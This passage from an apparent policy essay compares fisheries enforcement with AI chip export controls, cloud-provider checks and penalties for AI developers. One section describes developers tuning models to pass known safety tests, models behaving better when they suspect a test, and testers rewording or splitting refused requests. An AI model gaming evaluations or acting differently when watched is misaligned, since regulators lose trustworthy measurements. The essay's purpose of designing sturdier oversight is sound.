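Even the mystery shoppers measured the harm only indirectly. They could learn whether a stall had hake but not how much, since an ordinary customer wouldn't ask. The researchers also surveyed fishers, and those who supplied inspected markets were 24 percentage points more likely to say they had earned less that September than the year before. The fishers were recalling their earnings months later, but their answers suggest that the inspections affected fishing as well as the display of fish.

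### Replica servers in a warehouse

In the Super Micro smuggling case, the defendants allegedly concealed shipments of AI servers, much as a fisher might hide illegal catch in a cooler. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Super Micro co-founder and two other people used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. On paper, the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that it sent large numbers of them on to China in unmarked boxes, including $510 million worth in a few weeks of 2025.

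As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits. According to the indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), two of the defendants then worked to get the holds lifted. One of them allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

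In August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Fortune (2026) reports that the group allegedly had a team on site to set up thousands of replicas. According to KION, one auditor was allegedly off-site, being entertained at the buyer's expense, and received photos and videos of the replicas instead.

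The Commerce Department sent its own inspectors in December. Prosecutors say that the day before, a surveillance camera filmed a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun and others preparing for the visit by using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Some of the replicas had also stood in the warehouse for the August audit.

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Most of the story is still an allegation. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the third defendant has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

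If this account is true, the December inspection had two weaknesses that Chilean vendors would have recognised. The group knew when the inspectors were coming, and it had already been through a similar audit in August, which left it with a stock of replicas and some idea of what auditors look at.

Inspectors could have exposed the replicas by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see those machines run, because a replica can't compute anything even if its label is right. If every server is a replica, the first pick exposes the fraud. If only a tenth are, 30 random picks have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. The remote location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act would also expose replicas, because a replica can't reply to a message. Neither method would help if the auditor were complicit, so it also matters who appoints auditors.

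### Audits that are hard to prepare for

The most direct lesson from Chile is to inspect at random times. A data centre operator who knows the date of a visit could pause a forbidden training run or move it to another site for the week. Random visits cost more because staff have to be available at short notice, but in Chile the extra cost was only about 10 per cent. Inspectors would also need a right to enter data centres without notice, which a foreign government might refuse.

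Where surprise visits are impossible, inspectors can still keep secret what they will check. A company may know that inspectors will arrive on Tuesday but not which servers they will test or which week's records they will request. British Columbia's reviewers of fishing video rely on the same principle. In either case, the secret must not leak. Corrupt staff at the rhino reserves around Kruger told poachers where the rangers were, and a leaked inspection schedule would undo the benefit of choosing it at random.

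Random inspection can also spread a small agency's visits too thinly to deter anyone. Suppose that a vendor works in two markets and will stop selling hake in any market where the chance of a visit is above 15 per cent. If an agency has enough staff for a 20 per cent chance in one market, splitting the visits gives 10 per cent in each, and the vendor keeps selling in both. Concentrating on one market would stop sales there, though not in the other. With twice the staff, the agency could stop sales in both. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak reach the same conclusion for the long run. An export-control agency that can visit only a small share of chip buyers might therefore choose a high-risk group and inspect at random within it.

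Safety tests are also predictable when developers know the questions beforehand. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in a well-known test while the model still answers reworded versions. This can happen unintentionally, because test questions that circulate online can end up in the training data. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of the published requests but only 80 per cent of reworded ones. A regulator that relied on the published test would measure a failure rate of 1 per cent, when the rate that matters to the public would be closer to 20 per cent.

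Testers can make this harder by keeping a large private pool of questions, drawing a fresh sample for each test and retiring questions after use. They should also limit how often a developer can take the official test and see the score, since each attempt reveals something about what the testers look for. The Chilean evidence on frequency is too weak to prove this, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a developer that can adjust its model after every attempt.

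The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent AI models themselves often suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its test results will be better than its behaviour with customers, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

### A mystery shopper for AI services

For an AI service, a mystery shopper would be a tester who opens an ordinary account, pays the normal price and requests something the service is supposed to refuse. The tester would have to try again after a refusal, perhaps by rewording the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts, just as the Chilean shoppers asked for hake that wasn't on display. Comparing the results with the official test's would show how far to trust the official test. A large gap would suggest that the developer or the model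 had learned what that test looked like.

The same method could check whether companies that rent out chips investigate who owns their customers, as American rules now require. Testers could set up a company with a Chinese parent and try to rent a large amount of compute through it. If they chose providers at random and 20 out of 100 attempts succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 13 and 29 per cent. Test purchases from chip dealers could also replace some of the guesswork in Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling.

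The testers should probably be separate from the officials who impose fines. If a failed test led straight to a penalty, companies would try harder to spot the testers, and the measurements would become less reliable. In Chile, the researchers kept vendors' identities secret but could still reveal that vendors were passing off fresh fish as frozen, a trick they hadn't expected. An AI regulator could likewise learn which evasions were common and change its inspections to catch them, without knowing which companies had failed. It might ask for a company's name only when a failure was so dangerous that the company had to fix it at once.

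Covert testing of AI providers would be harder than covertly buying fish. Providers keep records of what customers ask, so a new account that made one dangerous request after another would soon stand out. Testers would need accounts with a believable history of ordinary use, and legal protection if they broke the provider's terms or obtained dangerous information. They would also need official approval to set up a test company with a false parent company, because without it they might be committing the offence they were testing for.

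Mystery shoppers can also test only what is for sale. They could find out how a chatbot responds to the public, but not how a developer uses a more capable model inside the company, or whether it is training one in secret. A tester can try an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge, but the results don't show how other users have modified their copies.

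## Can a few control points do the work of many patrols?

Surprise inspections and mystery shoppers, like ranger patrols, require someone to go wherever the offenders are. An agency can avoid much of that effort by inspecting at a control point that offenders have to use, such as a port or a cloud provider.

### What it costs to board a boat

In the United States, the Coast Guard boards fishing boats at sea, while the National Marine Fisheries Service does most of its checking at the dock. King, Porter and Price (2009) calculated in *Reassessing the Value of U.S. Coast Guard At-Sea Fishery Enforcement* that the Coast Guard spent an average of $397 million a year policing domestic fisheries from 2003 to 2006, which was 90.5 per cent of all federal spending on that work. They put the cost of a single boarding at $62,000 to $97,000. Most boardings found nothing serious, so the Coast Guard spent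 $1.7 million to $3.6 million for each significant violation it detected, and at least $5.5 million for each violation that ended in a penalty.

Dockside checks found far more violations than patrols did, and cost far less. A federal database lists about 8,000 violations between January 2001 and May 2006, of which NMFS reported 67 per cent and the Coast Guard 12.5 per cent. If NMFS spent all the federal money that the Coast Guard didn't, each violation it reported cost about $42,000, compared with more than $2 million for the Coast Guard. The comparison is rough, because the spending and the violations cover slightly different years and patrols may also deter violations, which these figures don't count.

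The Coast Guard believed that its patrols were deterring people, since about 97 per cent of the boats it boarded were obeying the rules. King and colleagues doubted this. Fishers' answers to their survey implied about 3,100 violations a year in the New England groundfish fishery alone, though some would have been minor. The Coast Guard was finding an average of 167 significant violations a year in all American fisheries. One explanation is "localized deterrence", in which skippers obey the rules only while a Coast Guard ship is nearby.

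Skippers can't stay away from the dock for long, and an inspector there can weigh the whole catch. But some offences are hard to see once a boat has tied up. Permit, gear and closed-area violations made up 65 per cent of the Coast Guard's reports, and fish from a closed area look like any other fish. A dockside inspector needs the boat's tracking record to detect fishing in a closed area, so ports can replace some patrols but not all.

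### Why owners choose a lenient flag

Within 200 nautical miles of a coast, a fishing boat has to follow the coastal country's rules. On the high seas beyond that, normally only the country where the boat is registered, called the flag state, can police it, and the owner chooses where to register.

Some countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee and rarely inspect them. These governments have little reason to pay officers to watch boats that never enter their waters. In Becker's formula, an owner who registers a boat there reduces the chance of punishment, *p*, and perhaps the penalty, *f*, without changing how the boat fishes.

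Registering a boat under a new flag can even exempt its owner from catch limits. Regional fisheries organisations set these limits for many high-seas stocks, but they bind only the countries that have agreed to them. A boat registered elsewhere can take the same fish without a quota, and this is much of what "unregulated" means in illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. Zhang (2025), in *China's accession to the port state measures agreement*, blames flag states' long-standing failure to control their vessels for making high-seas fishing harder to police.

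Owners also choose lenient flags for ordinary reasons, such as lower taxes and cheaper crews. A lenient flag, like a gap in a tracking record, is a reason to look more closely at a boat but doesn't prove wrongdoing by itself.

### Four steps at the port

Whatever flag a boat flies, someone has to bring its catch ashore to sell it. The Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty negotiated through the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and in force since June 2016, therefore gives much of the work to the port state, the country where the catch lands. It works like this:

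1. Before arriving, the skipper of a foreign vessel asks to enter one of the ports that the country has designated for such vessels. The request identifies the vessel and lists its fishing licences and the catch on board.
2. Officials check the request against lists of known offenders, tracking data and whatever the flag state can tell them.
3. If they have sufficient proof of illegal fishing, they refuse entry or let the vessel in only to inspect it. They also inspect a share of the other vessels. If an inspection gives clear grounds for suspicion, the vessel can't land its fish, refuel or take on supplies, except in an emergency.
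4. They send the results to the flag state and to other countries and fisheries organisations concerned.

Refusal penalizes the owner quickly because the port state doesn't have to win a court case or find the owner's money. A hold full of fish also loses value while the owner looks for another buyer. The fourth step matters as much as the third, because without it a vessel that one port turns away can arrive at the next with a clean record.

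Zhang counts 86 parties to the treaty. Because the European Union is a single party, the treaty covers more than 100 countries. China joined in April 2025, more than 15 years after the treaty's adoption in November 2009. Zhang attributes the delay partly to a fisheries management system that relied on patrols at sea and paid too little attention to ports.

### Has the port treaty worked?

Stanford University's *More scrutiny of domestic fleets could help deter illegal fishing* (2025) describes a study, led by Elizabeth Selig, of fishing vessels over 300 tons on the high seas. Between 2016 and 2021, the share of their estimated catch that they landed in countries in the treaty doubled. Much of that increase may have come from new members joining. Stronger evidence is that the average distance a vessel had to travel to reach a non-member country nearly doubled, so avoiding the treaty now takes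 more fuel and time.

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves, Reducing Opportunities for Illegally Caught Fish* (2026) scores countries from 1 to 5 on the risk that illegal fish will enter their ports. The global average fell 6 per cent, from 2.40 in 2017 to 2.25 in 2023. Risk also fell for countries outside the treaty, possibly because regional fisheries organisations adopted similar port rules. Vessels with a high risk of illegal fishing still tended to visit countries with weak rules or enforcement.

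The 6 per cent improvement is less encouraging than it looks, because one of the 16 indicators behind the score is whether a country has joined the treaty. Joining therefore lowers a country's score even if nothing changes in its ports. Indicators of a country's own rules and governance improved by about 8 per cent, while those based mostly on which vessels visited its ports improved by only 3 per cent. The fourth step is also still weak, because members make too little use of the treaty's electronic system for sharing inspection reports, which has run since 2023.

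### Coming home under a new flag

The largest gap concerns domestic vessels, those that land their catch in their own flag state. The procedure above applies to foreign vessels. Article 20 of the treaty calls for equally effective measures for domestic vessels but doesn't require identical ones, and many countries have neglected the article.

Foreign vessels made less than 3 per cent of the port visits that The Pew Charitable Trusts counted in 2023. Among the large high-seas vessels in Selig's study, the foreign share of port visits was higher but fell from 55 per cent in 2015 to 34 per cent in 2021. A country that inspects only foreign boats therefore checks a shrinking minority of port visits, even among the vessels that worry regulators most.

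An owner can also make a foreign vessel domestic by registering it in the country where it will land its catch. After the treaty took effect, vessels that had changed flag made 30 per cent more port visits to member countries compared with 2010 to 2015. Stanford University describes two related methods. A fishing boat can transfer its catch at sea to a carrier ship, where both fly the landing country's flag, or a vessel can register in an overseas territory whose ships the landing country treats as its own.

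The 30 per cent rise is consistent with deliberate evasion but doesn't prove it. Owners also change flags for tax reasons and to get fishing licences, and researchers could follow more boats in the later period because more of them carried transponders. The loophole exists whether or not it explains the rise, and a country can close it by inspecting its own boats to the same standard as foreign ones.

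The effect of China's membership will depend heavily on Article 20. The world's ten busiest fishing ports are all Chinese, and Chinese vessels make more than 99 per cent of the visits to them. If China inspects only foreign ships, joining the treaty will change very little at these ports. The 2023 data are too early to show the effect of its joining.

### Certificates and yellow cards

A large buyer of fish can act as a control point too. Since 2010, most sea-caught fish entering the EU has needed a catch certificate, in which the flag state confirms that the boat caught it legally. Customs officers can then stop a shipment even if all they know about the fishing trip is what is on the certificate.

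The weakness is that the flag state vouches for its own boats, and a lenient one may sign anything. The EU therefore puts pressure on the country as well. The European Commission issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, to a government that isn't controlling its fleet or its trade in fish. If the government doesn't improve, the Commission issues a red card and EU countries stop buying fish caught by its vessels.

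Thailand, a major seafood exporter, got a yellow card in April 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law, required tracking units on larger boats and began inspecting vessels as they left and entered port. The Commission withdrew the warning in January 2019. Vietnam got a yellow card in 2017 and still had it at the start of 2025. In 2022, the European Court of Auditors judged that the cards had prompted reforms in most of the countries that received them, but that uneven checks by EU members were weakening the certificates.

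This is decent evidence that warnings change laws. It is harder to tell whether they reduce illegal fishing, because the Commission chooses which countries to warn and nobody has a reliable count of illegal catches before and after. The Pew index doesn't resolve this, because a card itself raises a country's risk score. Exporters can also send suspect fish to buyers who check less, so the threat is strongest against countries that depend on European customers.

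### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

AI chips pass through a small number of companies. A few factories make them, server builders such as Super Micro assemble them into machines, and cloud providers rent out many of those machines. (Sites that host open-weight models are also control points, but for models instead of compute.) Checking these companies' customers should be far cheaper than searching for chips afterwards, though no study has measured the difference as King and colleagues did for boats.

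A cloud provider can follow much the same steps as a port state. Before renting out a large amount of compute, the provider asks who the customer is, who ultimately owns the customer and what the chips will be used for. It checks the answers against company registers and lists of banned buyers. If something looks wrong, it refuses the customer or asks for more evidence, and reports the case to the government. Banks have had similar "know your customer" duties for decades.

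In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed such a duty. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that American companies renting out raw computing power, and their foreign resellers, would have had to identify and monitor foreign customers and report to the government. The proposal rested partly on the 2023 executive order on AI, which has since lapsed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025.

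Other measures have had mixed fortunes:

| American measure | What it would do or does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed customer-identification rule, January 2024 | Make cloud providers identify and report on foreign customers | Not final by March 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | License chip exports worldwide, with some limits on cloud access | Never enforced, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
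| Chip sales policy for China, January 2026 | Make customer checks a condition of certain export licences | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear power over cloud rental | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Require licences for chips going to certain data centres | In force |

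A lack of legal authority has been one obstacle. BIS has held since 2009 that its powers over exported goods don't extend to cloud services, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The bill would change that by treating remote use of a controlled chip much like an export. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) advises cloud companies to expect that they would then have to verify customers and document transactions in more detail.

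*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspicious customers but wouldn't require them to. If a port treaty made reporting voluntary in the same way, the ports that earn most from suspicious vessels would be the least likely to report them.

Checking customers is also hard. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that shell companies can hide who owns a customer and private networks can hide where it connects from. A customer can also split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees its full size. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, though they are technically able to. Tan suggests strict checks on companies already on American blacklists and their affiliates,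 with an audit when a customer rents more than a set amount of compute. This would spare most customers, just as the port treaty exempts some small-scale fishing boats.

BIS already gives chip sellers a list of warning signs. These include a cloud company that can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China, and a data centre that can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered. Asking a data centre for this confirmation costs very little, but the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared for such a check with false leases, so sellers need to verify the answer independently.

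### Three routes into China

C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China. It identified three routes:

- Traders sent chips through third countries. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
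- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, which went through companies without the proper credentials.
- Importers with unclear owners bought chips in bulk. Megaspeed, which is under American investigation, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

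C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. The totals include only chips named in the available records, and a careful smuggler would avoid naming them.

The 50 shipments averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one high-end AI server, so customs officers would have to find many of them to make much difference. Megaspeed's imports were worth over 300 times as much as all 50 combined. Nobody has shown that most of Megaspeed's chips went to China, but the difference in scale suggests checking who owns a few very large buyers is a better use of an inspector's first month than opening crates.

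### The November 2026 rule

The American rule of November 2026 relies mainly on controlling chip sales. BIS didn't wait for Congress to give it power over cloud services. Tan had pointed out in May that the agency could already attach conditions to the American chips that foreign data centres need.

The rule's licence requirement for data centres that rent "significant" compute to Chinese companies applies worldwide, unlike the rest of the rule. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech was renting around 2,300 newer and more powerful chips in Indonesia. Tan considers that enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one, so the limit also covers rentals well below what frontier training needs.

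Morrison Foerster explains that a later change of use can also require a licence. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers, it needs a licence before it can rent them to a Chinese company above the limit. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat resembles refusal at a port, because American officials may struggle to fine a foreign data centre but can stop it from getting more chips.

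The other main part covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Johnson reports that most exports of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence, whoever the final customer is, because the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States can qualify for an exemption, provided the exporter reports the transaction.

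This exemption looks a little like the port treaty's gap for domestic vessels. It saves officials from reviewing sales to companies they can already investigate at home, but it also gives smugglers a reason to acquire or invent an American parent company. The reporting duty should help if BIS checks the reports. American-owned data centres must still follow the worldwide limit on renting to Chinese companies.

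The rule handles changes of nationality better than fisheries law does. A boat's legal nationality depends on its registration, which an owner can change with some paperwork, while American chip controls depend on the nationality of the parent company. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its older licence requirement for chip exports also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). To avoid the requirement, a Chinese company with a branch in Singapore would have to hide that it owns the branch.

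### When trade moves elsewhere

A control point stops an illegal shipment only if the extra cost of using the cheapest unguarded route is greater than the profit from the shipment. If the extra cost is lower, smugglers will still send the shipment, and the control point will only have reduced their profit by that cost.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one illegal fishing trip earns $100,000 and another earns $30,000, before any detour to a port outside the treaty. If the detour costs $20,000 in fuel and lost time, both trips are still profitable. If more ports join and the detour rises to $40,000, only the first trip is. A port treaty can therefore reduce illegal fishing even while some lenient ports remain outside it.

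This is harder with chips. Fish are heavy, perishable and cheap by weight, while a server worth $268,000 can be flown to almost any country. If a smuggler makes $50,000 on the server and a new route costs $2,000 more, closing the old route does little to deter smuggling. Lenient jurisdictions are therefore a bigger problem for chip controls than lenient ports are for fisheries, and controls based on a list of risky countries are likely to let chips through unless the list is nearly complete. Of the three transit countries that C4ADS identified, only Malaysia is among the five in the November rule, though the rule also restored licence requirements for several wider groups of countries.

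Renting chips makes it even easier to get around a control point, because the customer doesn't have to move anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" around limits on physical chips. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, about as many as the median estimate of smuggled chips. Some of these deals were in countries outside the list of five. The Chinese company Tencent, for example, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips. With only a country list, more business would have moved to Japan. The worldwide limit should discourage that, because Japanese data centres need American chips as much as Malaysian ones do.

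A Chinese company could still get around the new rule by renting 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, which would give it 7,500 without any centre passing the limit. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but running finished models wouldn't be. The company could also rent chips inside the United States. The rule appears to allow this, because selling a chip to an American data centre isn't an export. Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese customers towards American ones, and argued for restricting both together.

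The rule would still partly succeed after that move. American authorities can gather intelligence and serve legal orders more easily at home, which Tan thinks is probably why Chinese companies have preferred to rent elsewhere. Displacement may sometimes help regulators if it brings offenders to where regulators can see them. Similarly, a fisheries agency would rather have a suspicious trawler in its own port than in a lenient one.

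The wording of a law can also leave a way around its controls. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers companies that rent bare computing power, but apparently not those that train a model on a platform the provider manages for them. IAPS recommends covering both, since the same customer could use either. The House version is broad enough to cover ordinary software services, and perhaps access to AI models themselves. It would close more gaps, but it would also give BIS power over many harmless transactions.

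If American rules become too burdensome, foreign data centre owners could eventually stop buying the controlled chips, install Chinese ones and rent to anyone they like. A port state faces no equivalent risk, because nobody can land a catch without a port. For now, Tan reports, Chinese suppliers have too few AI chips to export many, so most large data centres have little choice. American control over cloud providers is therefore strongest while that shortage lasts, and strict rules could encourage China to end it sooner.

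China can retaliate with control points of its own. It makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. In 2025, the United States extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China then imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, partly in response to that extension and partly in response to American tariffs. Both governments later suspended the new restrictions for a year.

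## Do penalties that rise with each offence work better than drastic ones?

Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied long-lasting commons, thought that punishment for violations should usually start small. Indonesia did the opposite in 2014, when it began sinking foreign fishing boats. American authorities can now impose small fines on AI developers or force a model off the market, but they have few options in between.

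### Why start small?

Ostrom's 1990 study listed eight principles that long-lasting communities tended to share. The fifth is graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start small and rise when offences are repeated or more serious. Other users of the resource, or officials who answer to those users, impose the penalties.

A first offence may be an honest mistake, and punishing a mistake harshly loses the goodwill of someone whose cooperation the community needs. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues note in *Taking sanctioning seriously* (2021) that Ostrom stressed initial forgiveness as the most important feature of graduated sanctions. Game theorists had supposed that a commons could govern itself only by a "grim trigger", under which everyone responds to one person's cheating by cheating too, so one misunderstanding could ruin the arrangement.

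Repeated violations also help to show who is cheating on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one skipper in ten cheats deliberately and breaks a rule in half of all seasons, while the other nine each break one by accident in 5 per cent of seasons. If inspectors catch every violation, a skipper caught in one season has a 53 per cent chance of being a deliberate cheat. The chance rises to 92 per cent after violations in two seasons in a row and 99 per cent after three. Saving harsh penalties for a third violation in a row would therefore cut the share that fall on honest skippers from almost half to about 1 per cent.

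Raising penalties with gravity serves another purpose. Like a fine for each tusk, it gives an offender a reason to stop early.

Penalties that start small have a drawback: a first offence costs offenders little, and even less on average when detection is poor. In the New England groundfish fishery, a skipper who cheated on every trip would receive a third penalty only after about 28 trips. By then the illegal fish would have brought in about $153,000.

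### Commons that lasted and commons that failed

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies that tested or discussed Ostrom's principles. From the more detailed studies they extracted 77 cases of communities managing a shared resource. They recorded whether each community had succeeded over the long term and which of the principles it followed. Many cases lacked information on one point or another, so each principle has its own subset of cases:

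| | Cases | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 20 | 65% |
| No graduated sanctions | 16 | 25% |
| Monitors present | 42 | 76% |
| No monitors | 21 | 14% |

If graduated sanctions were unrelated to success, chance would produce such a strong association only about 2 per cent of the time. But the association doesn't show which caused which. A community whose members already trust each other may find it easier to agree on a scale of penalties and stick to it. The communities without graduated sanctions could also include some that punished every offender harshly and some that punished nobody, so the comparison can't show whether mild first penalties work better than drastic ones.

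The gap is wider for monitoring than for graduated sanctions, which fits the evidence from Luangwa and elsewhere that detection matters more than the size of the penalty. Graduated sanctions may also achieve little if they exist only on paper. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. Some critics doubt that close-knit communities need sanctions at all. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement over water rather than setting and imposing penalties.

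*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory game in which players shared a resource and could sanction one another. The experiment directly compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, which depended on how often a player had broken the rules before. It also compared systems the players chose with systems the experimenters imposed. Graduated sanctions did better than strict ones in the long term, but the evidence for letting players choose the system was only partial.

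This experiment is the most direct evidence for Ostrom's principle, because the experimenters controlled which sanctions the players used. It is also the furthest from AI regulation, since the players sanctioned each other as equals and none of them could make a fortune from a single violation or return under a new company name.

### Six stuivers a sheep

The historical evidence is less favourable to graduated sanctions. De Moor and colleagues analysed the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some of which lasted more than 600 years. Fewer than half of the rules in the Netherlands and Spain carried a penalty, compared with 79 per cent in England, where manor courts made the rules and users had less say. Graduated sanctions were rare everywhere, at 7 per cent in the Netherlands, 1 per cent in Spain and zero in England.

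In 1621, the Dutch common of Exel fined anyone who kept too many sheep 6 stuivers for each extra animal, and double for a second offence. At Coevorden, an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid 1 daalder. An owner who still hadn't branded them eight days after a second warning paid another daalder, and after a third warning lost the animals. Coevorden used graduated sanctions more than any other Dutch common in the study. A quarter of its graduated sanctions dealt with three urgent threats to crops and livestock: unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches.

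De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions were much less important than Ostrom suggested, but that may go too far. They selected commons that had lasted a long time, so they couldn't test whether commons with graduated sanctions were more likely to survive. They also had only written rules to work from. If neighbours usually gave a quiet warning before the first fine, the sanctions were graduated in practice.

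Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Ostrom's principle covers penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of an offence. De Moor and colleagues put penalties that varied with the circumstances or the offender's status in a separate category, which made up 27 per cent in Spain. For example, a common might punish an offence more heavily at night. The records are good evidence that a commons can last for centuries without raising penalties for repeat offences, but weaker evidence against fitting the penalty to the offence.

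### The skippers who cheat most

King and Sutinen's study found that a few chronic violators took most of the illegal catch in New England, so they proposed treating offenders differently. *CBL Scientist Warns Illegal Fishing Harming New England Fishery*, from the University of Maryland Center for Environmental Science, describes separate strategies for frequent, occasional and possibly accidental violators. According to the Lenfest Ocean Program, punishing all three groups severely could make the rules seem unfair and reduce voluntary compliance. Punishing chronic offenders lightly also does harm, because other fishers conclude that cheats are immune from punishment.

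Their proposal goes further than Ostrom's principle, because frequent offenders would face more inspections as well as heavier penalties. Suppose that, by watching known offenders closely, the agency detected 80 per cent of their violations and punished 80 per cent of those it detected. The chance of punishment would be 64 per cent, and at the earlier average penalty of $10,841, an offender would expect to lose about $6,900 per illegal trip. That is more than the $5,500 gain, so the agency could deter frequent offenders without raising the penalty.

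To improve detection, King and Sutinen would spend money on encouraging other fishers to help enforcement staff find and prosecute violations. Honest skippers have a motive to help because they lose catch to chronic cheats. The whole proposal is based on a survey and enforcement records, though, and the study didn't test it in practice. The proposal also assumes that an agency can identify frequent offenders. Where detection is poor, a skipper with a clean record may have broken the rules without being caught.

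### Indonesia sinks the boats

Indonesia was dealing with a large foreign fleet. Some owners disguised their boats as local ones to get fuel subsidies, while others under-reported their boats' size or forged permits. From November 2014, the government stopped renewing licences for foreign-owned and foreign-made boats, which barred 1,132 of them, and banned the transfer of fish between boats at sea. It also sank boats it caught fishing illegally, and had sunk 318 by the time *Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing* (Cabral, Mayorga and Clemence, 2018) assessed the results.

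The researchers concluded that the policies had cut total fishing effort by at least 25 per cent. Satellite images of fishing lights at night showed about 30 per cent fewer boats immediately after the ban, and AIS data showed that foreign boats' fishing hours had fallen by more than 90 per cent. But 25 per cent is not a firm minimum, because the number of boats seen at night fell by only 20 per cent in the researchers' preferred statistical model, which allowed for seasons and yearly trends.

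The ban probably caused most of the fall in foreign fishing. It removed more than three times as many boats as the sinkings did, including many of the largest. Most of the sunken boats came from Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia, but Chinese, Thai, Taiwanese and South Korean boats accounted for most of the fall in foreign fishing hours. The Gambia banned industrial fishing from late 2015 to mid-2017 and acted against corruption in its fisheries department. Foreign fishing there fell almost to zero, and Cabral and colleagues mention no sinkings.

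The sinkings may still have helped by deterring owners who had lost a licence from fishing without one. They may also have reduced fishing by small boats that carried no transponder, which AIS data would miss. The sinkings and the ban were part of the same campaign, so the data can't separate their effects.

The ban was drastic too, since it removed boats without proof that each had broken the law. It was valuable partly because it made violations easy to recognise. Once no foreign boat was allowed to fish in Indonesian waters, officers could inspect any that entered without first working out whether its permit was genuine.

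Indonesian boats soon began to replace the foreign ones. By mid-2015, fishing effort was rising again while foreign effort stayed low. Cabral and colleagues projected that, despite the crackdown, the catch of skipjack tuna would fall 37 per cent by 2035 if domestic fishing remained uncontrolled, but rise 14 per cent if domestic fishing was held to a sustainable limit.

The sinkings also depended heavily on one minister, Susi Pudjiastuti. Indonesia had sunk more than 500 boats by the time she left office in October 2019. The next minister, Edhy Prabowo, preferred to give seized boats to Indonesian fishers. It is unclear how much of the deterrent effect survived that change.

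### A million dollars, then three

Three American states and the EU can fine frontier developers:

| Law | In force | Maximum fine | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 72 hours |
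| EU AI Act | Fines since 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Without undue delay" |

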